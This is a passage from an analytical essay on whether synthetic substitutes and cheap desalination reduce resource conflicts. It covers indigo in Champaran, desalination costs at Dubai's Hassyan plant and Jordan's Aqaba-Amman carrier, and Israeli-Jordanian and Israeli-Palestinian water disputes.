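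The German dye reduced the area under indigo in Champaran from 95,970 acres in the mid-1890s to 8,100 in 1914. The planters made their tenants pay for release from growing the crop, even though the tenants could reasonably expect them to give it up altogether.

The form of payment depended on the planter's lease. The law normally limited rent increases by private contract to 12.5 percent, but allowed more when a landlord released a tenant from a duty to grow a particular crop. In villages they held permanently, planters used this exception to raise rents. Officials registered 30,710 such contracts between 1912 and 1914, with an average increase of about 60 percent. In villages on temporary leases, the estate would have collected the higher rent once the lease ran out, so the planters demanded a lump sum instead. They charged 50 to 60 rupees per acre, about four times what they had been paying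 for an acre's crop. Tenants without cash signed promissory notes or lost their cattle.

The planters maintained that their tenants agreed gladly. Thousands of tenants told Gandhi that they had signed under pressure, and a district judge accepted part of their case in 1915, finding that one factory had stopped its tenants from cultivating their land until they signed. Release from indigo did turn out to be worth a little more than it seemed in 1912. German dye stopped arriving when the war began, indigo became profitable again, and the planters had 26,848 acres under it by 1917. But Prasad writes that they made some tenants who had paid for their release grow it again.

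Gandhi arrived in April 1917 to collect the tenants' testimony, and refused an official order to leave. The government set up a committee of inquiry that included Gandhi, and accepted its main recommendation. The Hindu reported that the government's resolution described the tinkathia system as having "outlived its day". The Champaran Agrarian Act of 1918 abolished the compulsory crop and cut the rent increases by 20 percent at one company and 26 percent elsewhere. With the 26 percent cut, a tenant whose rent had risen by 60 percent still paid about 44 percent more than before the increase. The main estate also refunded 160,301 rupees of the lump sums, roughly a sixth of what Prasad estimates the planters had collected.

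The contest model compares a large prize with a small one but leaves out the period when the prize is shrinking. In 1912 the planters' right still had value but might soon have none, so they had reason to press their claim at once, like the declining country in the commitment problem. The tenants had reason to refuse any payment because indigo was nearing its end. The falling price therefore increased what each side stood to lose by giving way, and the quarrel worsened.

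### Were the conflicts already over?

Synthetic nitrates and indigo can't have ended conflicts that force or law had already settled. The dates rule out a large part of the credit that these inventions might seem to deserve:

| Dispute | Before the substitute | Substitute on sale | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain and Peru over the Chincha Islands | Spain withdrew in 1866 | 1913 | Already ended |
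| Chile and Peru over Tarapacá | Peru ceded it in 1883 | 1913 | Already ended |
| Chile and Bolivia over the coast | A truce in 1884 and a treaty in 1904 | 1913 | The claim to a port continued |
| Planters and tenants in Bengal | An official inquiry in 1860 | 1897 | Already ended |
| Planters and tenants in Champaran | Riots in 1867, but no lasting settlement | 1897 | Worsened, until a law ended compulsory indigo in 1918 |

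Synthetic nitrogen was driving down nitrate prices when Chile and Peru divided Tacna and Arica in 1929, but these provinces were not important sources of nitrate, and the United States had been trying to settle the dispute for years.

The strongest evidence that synthetic nitrogen reduced conflict comes from inside Chile. In 1891, Congress and the navy rebelled against President Balmaceda over his powers. They captured the nitrate ports for the export duties, used the money to buy weapons, and won. Forty years later, after nitrate revenue had collapsed, Chilean sailors mutinied over a pay cut, but the north no longer had comparable revenue for them to seize. The comparison suggests that synthetic nitrogen removed a source of money for future rebels, but that losing the revenue also caused unrest. The evidence is thin, because it rests on only two revolts and a worldwide depression helped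 cause the second.

Tenants who grew indigo in Bengal revolted in 1859, and the government's commission upheld almost all of their complaints. According to Prasad, the planters could not make a profit without coercion, so the crop soon disappeared from Bengal. This happened more than thirty years before synthetic indigo, which shows that a government could end such a conflict without a new technology.

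Champaran's tenants had much the same complaints, but the planters survived the riots of 1867 by paying slightly more for the crop. Tenants rebelled again in 1907 and 1908, partly because high grain prices had made indigo an even worse bargain. The government sent military police, and the courts convicted more than 300 people. The conflict began before synthetic dye, but the dye led to the higher rents and lump sums that were two of the main grievances Gandhi's inquiry took up in 1917.

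Planters in Champaran also had permanent leases on many villages, which they had obtained in 1888 by helping the main estate pay its debts. When the price of indigo fell, many factories in neighbouring districts closed, but the leases let the Champaran planters keep collecting money after the crop stopped being profitable. By 1928 indigo had practically disappeared from Champaran too. The German dye was back on the market, and the planters could no longer charge tenants for permission to stop growing indigo.

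## What free energy would do to the price of water

Hassabis's claim that cheap energy would end water shortages depends on how much of the price of water is energy and on how far people live from the sea. Distance matters because water sells for so little per ton. Saltpetre sold for about $50 a ton in 1913, enough to justify shipping it halfway round the world, so German factories could lower the price of nitrate everywhere. The cheapest new desalination plants sell a cubic metre of water, which weighs about a ton, for less than 40 cents, so a coastal plant does little for a town in the mountains.

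### How a plant removes salt

Some membranes let water through but hold back salt. With fresh water on one side of such a membrane and seawater on the other, the fresh water flows towards the salt, a process called osmosis. A pressure of about 27 bar (27 times that of the atmosphere) on the salty side stops the flow. A higher pressure reverses it, so that fresh water comes out of the seawater. A reverse osmosis plant works as follows:

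1. Pumps draw in seawater, and filters take out sand, algae and other solids.
2. High-pressure pumps push the water against the membranes at 55 to 70 bar.
3. A little under half of the water passes through. The rest leaves as brine, still at high pressure.
4. An energy recovery device uses the pressure of the brine to help push in new seawater.
5. The plant adds minerals and disinfectant to the fresh water and returns the brine to the sea.

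Desalinating seawater takes a minimum amount of energy that no better membrane can reduce. Pushing one cubic metre of water against 27 bar takes 2.7 million joules, or 0.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about what an electric kettle uses in 20 minutes. But the remaining seawater gets saltier as fresh water leaves it, so the pressure needed rises, doubling by the time half the water is gone. The average pressure is about 37 bar, which brings the minimum to about 1 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water. Lienhard (2018) gives the same minimum for a plant that recovers half of its seawater as fresh water.

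Whole plants use 3 to 4.5 kWh, according to Lienhard. Most apply the full pressure from the start, which takes at least 1.5 kWh even with perfect equipment, and the pumps and filters add to that. Bartels and Franks cite a fall from 7.3 to 2.4 kWh for the reverse osmosis step alone. Feinberg (2012) notes that energy recovery devices nearly halved consumption by capturing the pressure in the brine, which earlier plants wasted.

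Progress has since slowed. Hong, Park and colleagues write in *Seawater Reverse Osmosis (SWRO) Desalination* that energy use seems to have levelled off above the theoretical minimum. But Alsaati, Luhar and colleagues estimate from data on 39 plants that the best current methods could remove 69 percent of the energy used beyond that minimum. A plant that uses 3.5 kWh would then need about 1.8.

### What free energy would save

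Dubai's Hassyan plant is a good test because its price is among the lowest any plant has offered. In 2023 Dubai agreed to buy the plant's water for 30 years at about $0.365 per cubic metre (EnterpriseAM, *Dewa is buying water from Acwa Power's Hassyan plant*, 2023). The project costs $914 million and will make 180 million imperial gallons a day (Trends MENA, *ACWA Power is preferred bidder for DEWA's Hassyan seawater reverse osmosis plant*). At full output, that is 299 million cubic metres a year.

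Repaying Hassyan's $914 million cost over 30 years at 5 percent interest takes about $59 million a year, or 20 cents per cubic metre of water. Lienhard puts energy at 30 to 40 percent of the cost of desalinated water. The lower figure fits Hassyan better, because 40 percent would leave only 2 cents per cubic metre for costs other than energy and repayment.

| Part of the price | Now | With free energy |
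| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Energy | 11 cents | 0 |
| Membranes, labour, chemicals, repairs and profit | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Total | 36.5 cents | 25.5 cents |

Free energy would therefore cut the price by about 30 percent. The split is an estimate, because the company has not published its accounts, but other figures are similar. WaterWorld's *Economics of desalination* divides the cost of a standard plant equally among capital, energy and other operating costs, so free energy would remove a third of the cost.

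Hassyan's capital cost is not unusual either. MEED's *What the desalination pipeline signals for 2026* (2026) reports a price of $700 million for a Saudi plant that will make 500,000 cubic metres of water a day. MEED's *Spanish/local firm wins $544m Saudi desalination contract* describes a $544 million plant that will make 600,000. On the same loan terms as Hassyan, capital would cost 25 cents per cubic metre at the first plant and 16 cents at the second.

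If energy were free, engineers could leave out a plant's energy recovery devices and push more water through each membrane, which would save some capital. Steel and cement would also get cheaper, because making them takes a lot of energy. So the price could fall somewhat below 25.5 cents.

Interest rates affect the price of desalinated water about as much as energy does. If Hassyan's owners had to borrow at 10 percent, capital would cost 32 cents per cubic metre instead of 20, and the increase would slightly exceed the saving from free energy. Many poor countries pay such rates, so a poor country with free energy could still pay more for desalinated water than Dubai pays now.

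### Pumping the water to Amman

Lifting a cubic metre of water by 1,000 metres takes 1,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1,000 m = 9.81 million joules, or 2.7 kWh before losses. That is almost as much energy as an efficient plant needs to desalinate it.

Jordan has to both desalinate seawater and pump it far inland. Its only coast is on the Gulf of Aqaba in the far south, while most Jordanians live in and around Amman in the north. On 18 November 2026 the government launched a project to desalinate 300 million cubic metres a year at Aqaba and pipe most of it to the capital. The project should meet about 40 percent of the country's drinking water needs, and pumping is due to start by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *Jordan launches 6.6 bln USD water carrier project* (2026). The pumps will have to lift the water up to 1,100 metres above sea level, which takes at least 3 kWh per cubic metre.

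The real figure is higher because of friction in more than 400 kilometres of pipe and losses in the pumps. Tetra Tech's *AAWDC Project* (2022), an assessment of an earlier design, estimates that desalination would take 3.3 kWh per cubic metre, drawing in the seawater 0.8 kWh and pumping along the pipeline 4.8 kWh, averaged over all 300 million cubic metres. The total is about 9 kWh per cubic metre, more than half of it for delivery.

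In April 2026 Jordan's government and the developer agreed on an indicative price of $2.70 per cubic metre, down from about $3 in 2024, The Jordan Times reported in *Gov't signs technical, legal agreement for National Carrier Project*. If electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, the 9 kWh used per cubic metre cost 90 cents, and free electricity would lower the price to $1.80. At 5 cents per kWh, the price would fall only to $2.25. Even $1.80 is about five times what Dubai will pay at Hassyan without free energy.

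Hassyan will make almost exactly as much water per year as the Jordanian plant, but Jordan's project costs about seven times as much. MEED's *Jordan awards Aqaba-Amman water PPP contract* (2025) put the cost at $2 billion to $3 billion in January 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to $6.7 billion, including $4.5 billion of debt, according to EBRD (2026), a development bank that is lending up to $475 million. MEED's *Jordan's $6bn water project nears financial close* attributes the increase to additions to the original design, which was a plant and pipeline. The project now includes a solar park that will supply about 30 percent of its electricity.

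Jordan could not have financed this alone. Foreign donors are giving $663 million, and the government is contributing $722 million, the most it has ever budgeted for a capital project. A US government agency approved $1.8 billion in September, and MEED's *US DFC approves $1.8bn financing for Jordan National Water Carrier* (2026) reports that the developers will get up to $800 million of insurance against political risk. Such insurance typically covers losses from events like war or expropriation, so investors still want protection against the region's conflicts even though the project should make Jordan's water more secure.

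Free energy would not remove the burdens of subsidies, debt, construction and brine. Households will not pay the full $2.70, because the government will keep subsidizing water. Its water authority's debt is already about 12 percent of all public debt, and The Jordan Times reports that officials expect it to grow. Building the system will take four years and more than 4,000 workers at the peak, and the plant will discharge about 400 million cubic metres of brine into the gulf each year, according to IFC's *Aqaba Amman Water Desalination and Conveyance*.

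Once Jordan has spent the $6.7 billion, homes that now receive water one day a week should receive it on three, and the annual supply per person should rise from 60 to 110 cubic metres. But hydrologists define absolute scarcity as less than 500 cubic metres per person a year, so Jordan will remain one of the most water-scarce countries in the world.

Even with free energy, distance from the coast would also keep the ceiling price of disputed water high inland. A rival who seized a cubic metre of river water could save at most about 25.5 cents near the coast, while the maximum saving around Amman would be $1.80 or more.

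### Three nuclear plants for the Middle East

American politicians made a much bolder promise of cheap water in the 1960s. Lewis Strauss, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed nuclear desalination plants for the Middle East in the 1950s. Former president Dwight Eisenhower took up the idea after Israel fought its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee drafted a resolution calling for a $540 million version of the plan, and 51 senators (32 Republicans and 19 Democrats) sponsored the resolution, according to the Jewish news agency JTA.

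In the June 1968 issue of *Reader's Digest*, Eisenhower proposed building two nuclear-powered desalting plants on the Mediterranean and one on the Gulf of Aqaba, according to JTA's *Gen. Eisenhower Proposes Plan for Nuclear-powered Mid-east Desalting Plants* (1968). Together they would make more than a billion gallons of fresh water a day, over twice the flow of the Jordan's three main tributaries, and irrigate 1,750 square miles of barren land. The water would cost no more than 15 cents per 1,000 gallons, about a sixth of the cost with conventional fuels. The reactors would also power new industries.

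Private investors and governments would buy stock to pay for the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency would run the programme and make sure nobody used the uranium for weapons. Eisenhower thought the benefits would be so great that the hostile states "simply cannot afford to withhold their cooperation".

The figures for both water and price were optimistic. A billion gallons a day spread over 1,750 square miles is about 12 inches of water a year, but Weinberg's laboratory assumed 20 inches for a crop of wheat. In his 1967 lecture *The Coming Age of Nuclear Energy*, Weinberg had estimated about 15 cents for a future plant with an improved type of evaporator tube and cheap financing. Eisenhower presented this estimate for an unbuilt plant as the most anyone would have to pay.

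The construction budget also looks low. In 1964 Israeli engineers estimated that a single nuclear desalination plant for their country would cost $200 million to $250 million, according to *The United States, Israel, and nuclear desalination* (2015). Weinberg expected such a plant to make about 150 million gallons a day. Eisenhower's plan would have produced almost seven times as much water for little more than twice the money.

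Nobody built any of the three plants, and the main reason seems to have been money. American officials had already spent years considering the Israeli plant. The head of the US aid agency wanted any funding to come out of Israel's existing aid, and by December 1964 an American engineer was telling the Israelis of a "chill" in Washington. Israel was also campaigning for American combat aircraft, and its ambassador later urged his government not to let that push desalination off the agenda.

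In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, Seaborg told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in 1967 that an official study had found the Israeli plant's water would cost more to produce than it was worth, so somebody outside Israel would have to pay the difference. Seaborg still wanted to build that plant and another in Egypt. He argued that Israel would gain a supply its neighbours could not cut off, and that American help might persuade it to accept international inspection of its nuclear programme. Both were earlier projects than Eisenhower's three plants, but they relied on the same technology.

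Eisenhower expected cheap water to win the cooperation of hostile states. If Seaborg was right, the water was not cheap, and the United States would have had to subsidize it in the hope of political benefits. The plan therefore failed at its first step, supplying cheap water, and nobody found out whether Arab states would have cooperated for water at 15 cents.

### When the promised price arrived

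Eisenhower promised water at 15 cents per 1,000 gallons, or about 4 cents per cubic metre. US consumer prices have risen nearly tenfold since 1968, so that is about 38 cents per cubic metre in today's money. In his 1966 lecture, Weinberg also forecast that a plant in Los Angeles would make water for 22 cents per 1,000 gallons, and that the price would eventually fall below 10 cents, which he thought farmers could afford.

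| Forecast | Per 1,000 gallons | Per cubic metre in 2026 dollars | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weinberg, Los Angeles plant | 22 cents | About 60 cents | A Saudi contract beat it by 2020 |
| Eisenhower, three plants | 15 cents at most | About 38 cents | Dubai came close in 2023 |
| Weinberg, water for farming | Under 10 cents | Under 27 cents | Not yet reached |

The Saudi contract was for the Jubail-3A plant, at $0.413 per cubic metre. Later in 2020, Utico bid $0.277 to build a plant at Hassyan (MEES, 2020), which was below Eisenhower's price of about 30 cents in 2020 dollars. But ACWA Power later won the contract for the site at $0.365, slightly above Eisenhower's price, which was worth about 35 cents by then. Contract prices are also unproven until a plant delivers water, and Dubai was still building the first phase in January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Saeed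 Al Tayer inspects progress on the first phase*.

In 1966, Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge reactor-powered desalination plants would appear on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. He expected reactors to boil seawater and evaporators to collect the steam. Desalinated water took more than 50 years to reach the price he forecast for the first of these plants, and it did so through reverse osmosis. In his 1967 lecture, he said that modern evaporators used about a million British thermal units of heat per 1,000 gallons, or 77 kWh per cubic metre. Reverse osmosis needs 3 to 4.5 kWh of electricity per cubic metre, which takes 9 to 14 kWh of heat to generate because a power station uses roughly three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

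Desalination became cheap largely because engineers found a way to use much less energy, so free energy would save less now than it once would have. It would have lowered the price of distilled water in 1967 far more than it would lower the price of Hassyan's water today.

### What farmers can pay

Eisenhower wanted the water for irrigation, and farms still take about 70 percent of the water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. If energy were free, Hassyan's 25.5 cents would meet Weinberg's target for farming, but water at that target price is now too expensive for growing grain.

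In Weinberg's 1967 lecture, an acre of wheat takes 20 inches of water and yields 75 bushels, which works out to about one cubic metre of water per kilogram. At Hassyan's current price, that water would cost 36.5 cents, while a kilogram of wheat has sold for roughly 20 to 30 cents in most recent years. Free energy would lower the cost of the water to 25.5 cents, still about as much as the wheat is worth. At $1.80 a cubic metre in Amman, the water would cost at least six times as much as the wheat.

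Wheat sold for about 6 cents a kilogram in 1966, and the water needed to grow that kilogram would have cost less than 3 cents at Weinberg's target price. Grain prices have since risen much less than other prices, so water that costs the same in real terms now takes a far larger share of a farmer's income.

A country could still grow some food with desalinated water. Weinberg's colleague Philip Hammond calculated that growing a person's daily calories takes less than 200 gallons of water. At Hassyan's price, 200 gallons cost about 28 cents, which a rich country could afford in an emergency. Greenhouse growers can also pay more for water than wheat farmers can, because tomatoes and peppers earn more per cubic metre. But imported wheat would usually be cheaper than wheat grown with desalinated water.

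Desalination can help ordinary farmers indirectly if a city switches to seawater and leaves its river or well water to them. Jordan uses nearly 1 billion cubic metres of water a year, about half of it in homes, so a new supply of 300 million could free a lot of water for other uses. Who gets that water is a political decision. The government could give it to farmers, leave it underground to restore depleted aquifers, or let growing cities use it as well.

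## What desalination did to disputes over rivers and aquifers

Israel and the Palestinians both claim the Mountain Aquifer, which lies mostly beneath the hills of the West Bank. In 1990 the Israeli economist Gideon Fishelson calculated that the winner of that dispute would gain surprisingly little. Fisher and Huber-Lee (2012), in *Using Economics for Sustainability, Efficient Management, and Conflict Resolution in Water*, updated the calculation in 1995 dollars. Desalinating seawater on the Mediterranean coast cost about $0.60 per cubic metre, so water in Tel Aviv or Gaza could not be worth more than that. Pumping water from the aquifer and piping it to the coast cost about $0.40. Each cubic metre therefore saved its owner at most $0.20, and 100 million cubic metres, a large amount in this dispute, were worth at most $20 million a year, less than the price of a single fighter plane.

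The best argument that desalination should calm water disputes is that its cost limits how much a disputed source can be worth, and economists can estimate that limit. Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, worked with Israeli, Jordanian, Palestinian and other experts on a computer model that estimates what a country would lose by giving up a particular source. One such source is the Banias springs on the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. The springs feed the Jordan River, and people sometimes describe them as a major obstacle to peace. In the model, losing all 125 million cubic metres a year from the springs would have cost Israel at most $5 million in 2010 if rainfall was normal, and less than $40 million if natural supplies fell by 30 percent.

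Yet when Lebanon announced plans to pump water from the Hasbani, which like the Banias feeds the Jordan, Israel called it a cause for war. Fisher and Huber-Lee estimated that the loss of this water would be in the same range as the loss of the Banias. Either the Israeli government badly misjudged the value of the water, or it was also defending something else.

Desalination has become cheaper since Fishelson's day. At the 36.5 cents per cubic metre that Dubai will pay at Hassyan, desalinated water would cost less in Tel Aviv than water from the aquifer, and coastal cities would have no financial reason to want the aquifer. The hill towns above it would still have one, because desalinated water has to be pumped uphill to them. If that adds $0.40 to Fisher's $0.60, and a town can pump from the aquifer for $0.20, each cubic metre of aquifer water is worth up to $0.80 to the town, four times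 its value to Tel Aviv.

Fisher and Huber-Lee would see this difference as an opportunity. They treat a dispute over water as a dispute over money. In their view, owning a river entitles a country to the money its water would fetch, and who should use the water is a separate question. They propose that neighbours trade short-term permits to use each other's water, at prices the model calculates. They estimate that, with ownership split roughly as it is now, the Palestinians would have gained $172 million in 2010 from trading with Israel and sharing new infrastructure.

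In *No Easy Exit*, Richards and Singh (2000) answered an earlier version of this argument, in which Fisher valued the region's water at $110 million a year for 1995 and at most $500 million by 2020. They welcomed his estimates but denied that ownership and use are separate questions. People tend to demand about three times as much to give up something they own as they would pay for it. A buyer also needs assurance that the seller will keep delivering. No court can force a government in the region to supply water, and the neighbours do not trust one another's reputations. The remaining safeguard is that a seller who cuts off the water would lose something else it values, such as a peace treaty. Without that safeguard, water trading has the same commitment problem as any other deal between rivals.

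### A plant in reserve

Weinberg expected a desalination plant to protect Israel's Jordan River project even if the plant stood idle. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, thought that something like this had already happened. In March 1966 he told President Johnson, in *Letter From Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, that the announcement of a joint American-Israeli desalination project had done much to halt the Jordan River crisis. The Arab states had planned to divert the river's sources before they reached Israel. According to Wiesner, the Arab states lost interest in this difficult plan once they heard that Israel could get water from the sea, and the Israelis came to fear the plan less.

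The timing does not support Wiesner's account. Syria began digging its diversion canal after Johnson announced the project in February 1964. Israel then attacked the works with tanks and aircraft in 1965 and 1966, which is a simpler explanation for why the digging stopped. Wiesner was also trying to persuade Johnson to back a larger plan, which would give Egypt and Israel nuclear desalination plants in return for limits on their weapons. Johnson's aide Robert Komer passed on the letter, calling the plan a "glorious scheme" and a long shot.

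The United States never built the plant. In June 1967 Israel captured the Golan Heights, including the Banias springs, and in 1994 it made peace with Jordan. By the time Israel began large-scale desalination in 2005, the project Weinberg wanted to protect was no longer in much danger, so his prediction never got a fair test.

### Counting disputes before and after

Walschot and Katz (2022), in *Desalination and Transboundary Water Conflict and Cooperation*, made the first statistical comparison of water disputes before and after countries adopted large-scale desalination. They studied six cases, one of which covers Israel's relations with both Jordan and the Palestinians. They used a database from Oregon State University that scores each interaction between governments over shared water from −7 (most hostile) to 7 (most cooperative). The database ended in 2008, so they scored events up to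 2018 themselves. That gave them 521 events since 1948, 394 before desalination and 127 after.

The simplest test is whether cooperative events became a larger share of all events, excluding neutral ones. The p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the underlying share had not changed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Case | Cooperative before | Cooperative after | Events after | p-value |
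| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel and Jordan | 51% | 67% | 9 | 0.34 |
| Israel and the Palestinians | 57% | 25% | 8 | 0.07 |
| Israel and Turkey | 82% | 0% | 1 | 0.03 |
| United States and Mexico | 58% | 75% | 60 | 0.007 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 68% | 50% | 16 | 0.12 |
| Saudi Arabia and Jordan | No events | 78% | 9 | – |
| Cyprus and Northern Cyprus | 100% | 100% | 2 | – |
| All cases | 59% | 66% | 104 | 0.07 |

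The slight overall improvement comes entirely from the United States and Mexico. Without them, the cooperative share falls from 59 percent to 55 percent. The two countries have discussed building joint plants, and even an American plant in Mexico to replace water the United States owes. But seawater provides only a tiny part of the water either country uses, so desalination is unlikely to explain most of such a large change.

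The result for Israel and Turkey rests on a single hostile event. An event picked at random from before desalination had an 18 percent chance of being hostile, so this one is very weak evidence of a change, despite the p-value of 0.03.

Walschot and Katz ran two other kinds of test. One compared the average score before and after adoption, which takes account of how hostile or friendly each event was. For all cases together, a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction, gave a p-value of 0.046. They chose the direction based on which way the scores had moved, which makes a chance result look twice as convincing as it should. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, gave a p-value of 0.091. When they used only the 15 years on either side of adoption, the United States and Mexico were the only pair to pass the two-tailed test.

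The last test used a regression to check whether the trend shifted when desalination began. Over the full period, several cases showed a significant shift, some towards cooperation and others towards conflict. Within the 15-year window, only the United States and Mexico showed a significant shift, and time and desalination together explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

The samples are too small to reliably detect an effect of desalination, so these results do not rule one out. Six of the nine later events between Israel and Jordan were cooperative. If seven had been, the cooperative share would have risen from 51 to 78 percent, and the increase would still not have been statistically significant.

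Walschot and Katz also read official documents, news reports and earlier research on each case, and judged whether conflict and cooperation had each gone up or down:

- Conflict fell and cooperation grew between Israel and Jordan, the United States and Mexico, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan.
- Conflict and cooperation both fell between Israel and the Palestinians, Israel and Turkey, and Cyprus and Northern Cyprus.
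- Conflict grew and cooperation fell between Singapore and Malaysia.

The conclusion about Israel and the Palestinians seems to contradict the table, in which hostile events became a larger share of the total. Both kinds of event became rarer, but cooperative events declined more. The database records 18 cooperative events and 11 hostile ones in the 15 years before Israel adopted desalination, and two cooperative events and six hostile ones from then until 2018.

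Even these counts may be misleading. The combined number of cooperative and hostile events between Israel and Jordan fell from 102 to nine over the same periods. The peace negotiations of the 1990s must have produced an unusually large number of events, and Walschot and Katz may have recorded fewer after 2008 than the database's own staff would have. The database also relies heavily on English-language and European news. Three of the seven pairs in the table involve Israel, so a change in Israeli politics could affect all three.

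The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group of neighbours who did not desalinate, so other events could explain any change it finds. Hamas, for example, took control of Gaza in 2007, two years after Israel began large-scale desalination. Walschot and Katz conclude that desalination's effect depends on the wider politics of each case, and that governments should not treat it as a technological fix. A follow-up on Cyprus and the Arab-Israeli conflict, *Desalination and transboundary water governance in conflict settings* (2024), also found no consistent trend. Both conclusions fit the data, but the tests may have been too weak to detect a modest benefit.

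### Israel and Jordan

Israel and Jordan agreed on how to share their rivers in their 1994 peace treaty. Large-scale desalination began in Israel eleven years later, so it can't have led to the agreement. The treaty mentions desalination as a future source of water and commits Israel to supply Jordan with 50 million cubic metres of water a year at a nominal price.

Desalination gave Israel more water to spare. Seeberg's *Israeli Hydro-Hegemony and the Gaza War* reports that by 2018 it provided 70 percent of the water in Israeli homes. Israel has also built a system to send desalinated water inland to the Sea of Galilee, once its main source of fresh water. In 2021 it agreed to sell Jordan another 50 million cubic metres a year for three years, which doubled its supply to Jordan. Dawn's *Israel agrees to double water supply for Jordan* reported that this sale was outside the two countries'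 peace treaty.

The two governments signed a declaration of intent for a much larger exchange in November 2021. Jordan would build 600 megawatts of solar capacity and export the electricity to Israel, which would send back 200 million cubic metres of desalinated water a year (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Israel, Jordan to Partner in Water-for-Energy Deal*). Israel has a long coast but little spare land, while Jordan has plenty of sunny desert and a very short coast. Aviram, Katz and Shmueli had argued in *Desalination as a game-changer in transboundary hydro-politics* (2014) that desalination could turn a zero-sum dispute over a river into an ordinary trade like this one.

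Jordan pulled back first. In November 2023, six weeks into the Gaza war, its foreign minister, Ayman Safadi, said it would not sign the final agreement. The exchange could have raised Jordan's water supply by roughly 20 percent, according to Wendel (2023). Jordan is one of the driest countries in the world, but it turned down the water for political reasons. Public anger over Gaza was intense, and millions of Jordanians are of Palestinian origin.

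The existing sales lasted longer. INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, still called water an "exceptional success story" in relations between Israel and Jordan. But Ynet reported that when the three-year sale ran out in 2024, Jordan asked for a five-year extension and Israel granted six months. The extra water stopped in November 2025, and The National's *Israeli water supplies to Jordan drop by half* (2026) linked the lapse to tension over Gaza and the West Bank.

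According to *The Resource Politics of Cold Peace*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Israel has reportedly told Jordan that it will renew the water sale only if Jordan restores fuller diplomatic relations and softens its criticism, though neither government has confirmed this. In July 2026 Israel was considering talks in Abu Dhabi to revive both the sale and the solar exchange (Eichner, 2026, *Israel weighs Abu Dhabi summit to revive Jordan water deal*). The sale had still not resumed on 12 November, when i24NEWS reported King Abdullah's warnings about water in *Jordan's water crisis deepens as Israel supply deal expires* (2026). Six days later Jordan launched its own plant at Aqaba.

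Throughout the dispute, Israel has kept supplying the 50 million cubic metres that the treaty requires. Jordan lost the other supply, which it had only under a short contract. The seller, the buyer and the quantity were the same for both, which makes this a useful test of the argument between Fisher and his critics. Israel would have had to break the peace treaty to cut off the treaty water, which is the kind of safeguard that Richards and Singh described. The permits that Fisher and Huber-Lee propose would also be short-term, so a seller could likewise refuse to renew them.

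Israel has leverage over Jordan because the water it withheld is expensive to replace. Jordan expects to pay $2.70 per cubic metre for water from Aqaba, and replacing the lost supply at that price would cost $135 million a year. The Aqaba plant is not due to start pumping until the end of 2030, but it will then produce six times as much water as Israel withheld. RUSI argues that Israel's refusal to supply the water will speed up Jordan's move to its own supply and so weaken Israel's influence in the long run.

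The dispute over the rivers had already eased before desalination, and a new one has started over the sale of desalinated water. The timing of the new dispute fits the bargaining model, in which a country about to lose its leverage has a reason to use it while it can. The motive probably doesn't fit, because Israel's reported demands concern Gaza and diplomacy.

### Israel and the Palestinians

Palestinians have much less water than Israelis. Seeberg estimates that annual water use for all purposes in 2023 was 140 cubic metres per person in Israel, 150 in Israeli settlements, 80 among Palestinians in the West Bank and 60 in Gaza. Israel controls roughly 80 percent of the Mountain Aquifer's water and the Palestinians 20 percent, according to Fisher and Huber-Lee, and the Palestinians get nothing from the Jordan River.

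An interim agreement in 1995 recognized Palestinian water rights in the West Bank but left the amount of water to a final peace settlement. The agreement was meant to last five years, but the final settlement never came. Under Israeli military orders, Palestinians still need the army's permission to build new water infrastructure, and Seeberg writes that this permission is almost impossible to get.

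Gaza has a coast, so cheap desalination should help it more than the West Bank. Its 2.1 million people used about 126 million cubic metres of water in 2023, or 60 cubic metres per person. A plant less than half the size of Hassyan could make that much, and at Hassyan's price the water would cost $46 million a year. Walschot and Katz report that Palestinian plans for a large plant ran into Israeli security concerns over the building materials. Gaza had a few small seawater plants, but they depended on electricity and fuel that came through Israel, which cut off the power after Hamas attacked in October 2023. A UN human rights expert then called on Israel to "stop using water as a weapon of war". The main obstacles in Gaza were blockade and war, which cheaper desalination would not have removed.

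Critics say desalination helped Israel avoid a settlement with the Palestinians. Israel offered to sell them desalinated water, as it had to Jordan. According to Walschot and Katz, many Palestinians saw the offer as a way to avoid reallocating natural water. Walschot and Katz also cite Feitelson and Rosenthal, who suggest that governments often adopt desalination to put off difficult political decisions. Seeberg similarly argues that secure water supplies give Israel less reason to seek a comprehensive peace.

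Richards and Singh note that Israeli spokesmen often reply that existing users should keep their rights to the water because they paid to develop it. Palestinians answer that the rain falls on their land. Israel's Water Authority has also argued that Israel supplies more than the 1995 agreement requires, and that the Palestinians could have more if they treated their sewage and repaired leaking pipes. The best point in Israel's favour is that desalination increases the total amount of water, which dividing the aquifer differently would not do.

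That point does not settle the matter, because quantity is not the only concern. Jordan's experience gives the Palestinians a good reason to want rights to natural water instead of a contract for desalinated water. The price also matters more to them than to Israel. By Seeberg's income figures, $20 million a year is about 0.09 percent of Palestinian national income and 0.004 percent of Israel's.

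Cheap desalination lets Israel give up water from the aquifer at very little cost, but it also reduces Israel's need for an agreement. If water were the main issue, the low cost should have made a concession likely, but Israel has not made one in the two decades since it began large-scale desalination. Control over the aquifer is tied to control over the land above it, the future of the settlements and the terms of any Palestinian state, none of which Fishelson's calculation includes.

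Desalination has also given Israelis and Palestinians new things to dispute. Sewage in the sea is mainly a problem for swimmers and fish until a country starts desalinating seawater, when it can also threaten the drinking supply. Salty groundwater that nobody wanted becomes worth treating. Walschot and Katz cite earlier work by Katz which found that the two sides have quarrelled over both.

### Singapore and Malaysia

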